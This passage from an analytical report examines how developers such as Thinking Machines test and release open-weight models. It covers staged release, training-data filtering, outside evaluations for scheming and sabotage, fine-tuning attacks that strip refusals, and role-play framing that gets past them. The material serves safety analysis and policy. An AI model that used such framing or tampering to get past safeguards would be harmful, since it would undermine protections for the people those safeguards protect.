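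The company then assesses the model, including what harm it could do once someone removes its guardrails, and the conditions it would be released into, such as whether organisations can patch their systems early or detect an attack in progress. Its rule is to choose "the most open option the evidence supports" at each step. Under this rule, a developer can hold a model back today and publish the same model later, when defences have improved.

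Thinking Machines tested Inkling in three ways before release. First, its staff tested the model's knowledge of weapons and hacking and its ability to use that knowledge in realistic settings. They also tested it on harmful prompts paired with similar harmless ones, in 17 languages and in text, images and audio. Four outside organisations then tested the model. FAR.AI looked for dangerous chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and hacking abilities, Apollo Research looked for scheming and sabotage, and Scale AI and Handshake AI covered general misuse and conversations with vulnerable people. The third test was the fine-tuning study, which was meant to bring out the worst the model could do.

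Thinking Machines found that Inkling was unlikely to add material risk. This finding concerns only marginal risk, so it doesn't establish whether Inkling falls below a fixed level of danger. The *Inkling Model Card* reports the conclusion without any weapons or hacking scores. However, Thinking Machines says that matching other open models is "important but not sufficient", and that it also considered whether Inkling made harmful abilities easier to use.

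That extra question matters for the smaller version. Inkling has 975 billion parameters and needs at least 600 gigabytes of processor memory even when compressed. According to Thinking Machines' *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026), the 276-billion-parameter Inkling-Small needs 180 gigabytes and can run on a single Nvidia B300 processor, yet it scores 40 on a general index where Inkling scores 41. Many more people could run it privately. However, Inkling-Small is worse at recalling facts, scoring 20.6 per cent on SimpleQA Verified compared with Inkling's 43.9. That might limit its help with biology, where obscure facts matter, though a web browser would partly make up for this.

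The safeguards inside Inkling played little part in this reasoning. In the model card, the developer says only that data curation may include filtering "to advance safety or other objectives", and doesn't name a subject. Refusal training seems to have received more attention, since Inkling scored 78.0 per cent on the FORTRESS attacks, the highest of the open models in the developer's comparison. Even so, the developer acknowledges that Inkling sometimes complies with harmful requests that are framed as role-play or worded indirectly. It advises companies to add classifiers such as Meta's Llama Guard instead of relying on refusals alone.

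Inferring Thinking Machines' beliefs from what it built into the weights of an open model would lead to the wrong conclusion. The company recommends classifiers for the model but cannot enforce their use, and it published the weights for another reason.

Customers who fine-tune Inkling may also weaken its refusals by accident. Özcan and colleagues describe research in which well-meaning users damaged a model's safety training, and standard tests often missed the damage. The Indian Express points out that organisations would be responsible for the safety of their own fine-tuned versions. This is a considerable burden, since Inkling's main attraction is that customers can change it.

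#### Releasing in stages

Thinking Machines lists monitored API access, hosted fine-tuning and the vetting of defenders as possible stages before publishing a model's weights. It had already tried a short version of this with Inkling-Small, which it previewed on 15 July. It held the weights back for testing and published them on 30 July.

Thinking Machines went further with the next generation. The Tribune's *Thinking Machines unveils Inkling 2 Small model with 594 billion parameters* reported on 6 November that the model would be available first through Tinker, with closed weights. The company intended to publish the weights the following week, after outsiders finished safety testing. Until then, customers could fine-tune private copies on machines that Thinking Machines controls, so the company could see what they tried to do with the model.

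Casper and colleagues count staged release among the few approaches specific to open weights, because a developer can watch for unexpected uses and change its plans before the release becomes permanent. But a stage is a real test only if a bad result would stop the next one. One week leaves little time to find a problem, let alone fix it, and Thinking Machines announced its intended timing before it had the results. The company argues in general terms that stages have to move quickly, because defenders learn little from a model that others have already surpassed. The hosted stage also costs Thinking Machines nothing commercially, because Tinker is the product it sells.

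#### Separating dangerous skills from general ones

Thinking Machines hopes eventually to publish strong models that lack particular dangerous abilities. It is interested in reducing abilities that depend on specialised knowledge, either by choosing the pretraining data or by intervening later, but calls this "an active research question rather than an established solution." A statement like this is better evidence of a developer's opinion of filtering than the presence of a filter, because the developer says whether it considers the method proven.

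Research gives some reason for hope about filtering training data. Rathi and Radford found that a model trained on filtered data could still learn to behave properly on the subject it had missed, so a developer can use both filtering and refusal training. Casper and colleagues think the wider evidence favours filters that cover an entire field of science or engineering. Filters aimed at narrow scientific topics, or at tendencies such as toxicity, have done worse. They consider it an open question whether filtering can separate attack from defence in computer security, and Moonshot's small reduction in hacking skill suggests this may be hard.

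AE Studio, which develops AI products and researches alignment, said in a press release that its research had been cited by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as a promising way to make open-weight models safer. The release promotes AE Studio's own work, so it is weak evidence that the method is effective. It does show that Anthropic, which hosts its own main models, is interested in safeguards built into the weights.

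### The case for taking the split at face value

The original inference has a reasonable defence. Developers know much more than they publish, including how often their classifiers fail, how much their filters remove and what their testers managed to extract. When a company with that information spends money on a safeguard, that is evidence that it expects the safeguard to work.

Some of the choices in the table also took extra work that developers did only for the open model. OpenAI halved several biology datasets for gpt-oss but not for o4-mini. EvolutionaryScale built a filter for the small ESM3 model, and Meta added safety training to Muse Spark Open before publishing its weights. Each company could have done the same for its hosted models. The simplest explanation is that the companies expected these measures to matter more once people could download the model.

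This is persuasive, but it supports a narrower conclusion than the one about trust. It shows that the developer thought a measure was worthwhile for an open model, where server-side safeguards were unavailable. A company might think filtering is quite weak and still use it on a downloadable model because a weak safeguard is better than none. Casper and colleagues argue that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so a developer can at best make tampering laborious. A developer who accepts this and still filters is not showing much confidence in filtering.

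The choice also reflects what the developer expected before seeing the result. Before pretraining gpt-oss, OpenAI decided to halve the biology data, and it later reported little benefit. Someone who looked only at that choice would think OpenAI still held a view it had since given up, or at least qualified.

### What would be better evidence

A decision to withhold a model's weights can be more informative than a list of safeguards. OpenAI, Google and Meta could have published the weights of Astra, Argon and Muse Wonder with filters and refusal training, but they kept all three models on their own servers. This suggests they don't think safeguards built into the weights can replace those around a hosted model. However, these are also the models the companies most want to sell, so a company with no safety concerns might have done the same.

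A company would reveal more about its judgement if it wanted to publish a model and stood to gain from it, but cancelled the release because the safeguards did not survive tampering. None of the seven developers is known to have done this. OpenAI postponed gpt-oss for more safety tests and Thinking Machines held back Inkling-Small, but both companies later released the models.

In the opposite case, a developer would release a model that it rates above its own danger threshold and justify the release only by safeguards built into the weights. No company in the table has said it did this. Muse Spark Open might qualify if Meta's full report shows that the model was high risk without its safeguards. Kimi K3.1 Pro might count as High on OpenAI's scale, but Moonshot doesn't use that scale, and the model's remaining ability to write exploits is better evidence of the risk Moonshot accepts than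 of its confidence in data removal.

Filtering training data adds another complication, because thresholds measure ability and a good filter lowers it. A model made safe by filtering would stay below the threshold, so its release would look the same to outsiders as the release of a model that was never dangerous. To show that the filter made the difference, a developer would have to train two versions and demonstrate that the unfiltered one crosses the threshold, while the filtered one stays below it even after fine-tuning on the missing material.

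So far, developers have done only parts of this. EvolutionaryScale and Moonshot trained both versions but are not known to have tried to restore what they removed or to have measured either version against a danger threshold. OpenAI set a threshold and ran a fine-tuning attack but had no unfiltered gpt-oss for comparison. The UK AI Security Institute compared filtered and unfiltered protein models and restored the missing data, but had no agreed danger threshold to measure them against.

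Developers may soon have to show more of their judgement. Casper and colleagues cite estimates that the best open models trail the best closed ones by 6 to 12 months. OpenAI first treated a hosted model as High capability in biology in July 2025, so that lag would put downloadable models at a similar general level by the middle of 2026. The developer of such a model can no longer just point to its low ability, and has to keep the model on its servers, argue that others have already published something as dangerous, or show that its filter works.

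### Proposals for a common release standard

Outsiders have to guess at developers' reasons partly because no common rule requires developers to give them. Özcan and colleagues found no widely adopted standard for when developers should publish an advanced model's weights, so one company can judge a model too dangerous to release while another publishes its equivalent after hardly any testing. Companies' own promises have not solved this problem. Özcan and colleagues criticise Meta for publishing its Llama 4 models in 2025 without a public assessment against its own safety framework, although the framework did not commit Meta to disclosing such an assessment at the time.

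The Centre for Future Generations proposes tiers, in which a developer earns greater openness by demonstrating safety. The think tank's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* adds that more advanced systems should face stricter conditions, and that in future only verified users might be able to get some weights. Restricting downloads to verified users would keep out casual misusers and leave universities and hospitals with most of the benefits. But any one of those users could leak a copy, by accident or on purpose, and the developer couldn't recall it. The restriction works best for models that would be harmful if widely available but not catastrophic if only a few people had them.

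*AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*, by a former OpenAI employee, argues that companies underestimate danger unless they train special versions of their models to show how far someone could push them at, for example, designing biological weapons. It says only OpenAI has committed to doing this, and finds limited evidence that OpenAI has followed through. The gpt-oss study is good evidence that it has done so for its open models, and Thinking Machines has run a similar study. But neither company has published a threshold that competitors could adopt, so developers running the same test could draw different conclusions from the same score.

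A disclosure standard would give the most direct evidence of what developers believe. O'Brien and colleagues found that chatbot developers give few details of their filters, so researchers can't tell why one worked and another did not. Casper and colleagues want developers to be open about methods and evaluations as well as weights. Companies can fairly object that an attacker would learn what removed material to put back from a detailed account of a filter. They could instead publish the amounts filtered and the test results, and show the details only to outside reviewers, as OpenAI did with METR.

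Any standard would need support from companies that mostly favour open weights. *Open Questions On Open Weights*, an Astral Codex Ten blog post, reports that OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and more than a hundred others signed an open letter in favour of them. Supporters argue that bad actors will obtain open models anyway and that everyone else can use them for defence. The post objects that the letter hardly addressed the industry's expectation that open models will have dangerous hacking abilities within a year.

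Anthropic did not sign, and made what the post calls an ambiguous statement supporting open models without dangerous capabilities. According to AE Studio's press release, Amodei was clearer, saying that Anthropic has never called for a ban and that safety testing should determine whether an open model increases risk. This is close to what Özcan and colleagues propose. Anthropic also points out a limit of every release standard. Its concern about authoritarian governments using AI for military power or repression applies whether or not a model's weights are public, and it thinks the most dangerous model may be one that a developer trains in secret and gives only to an army.
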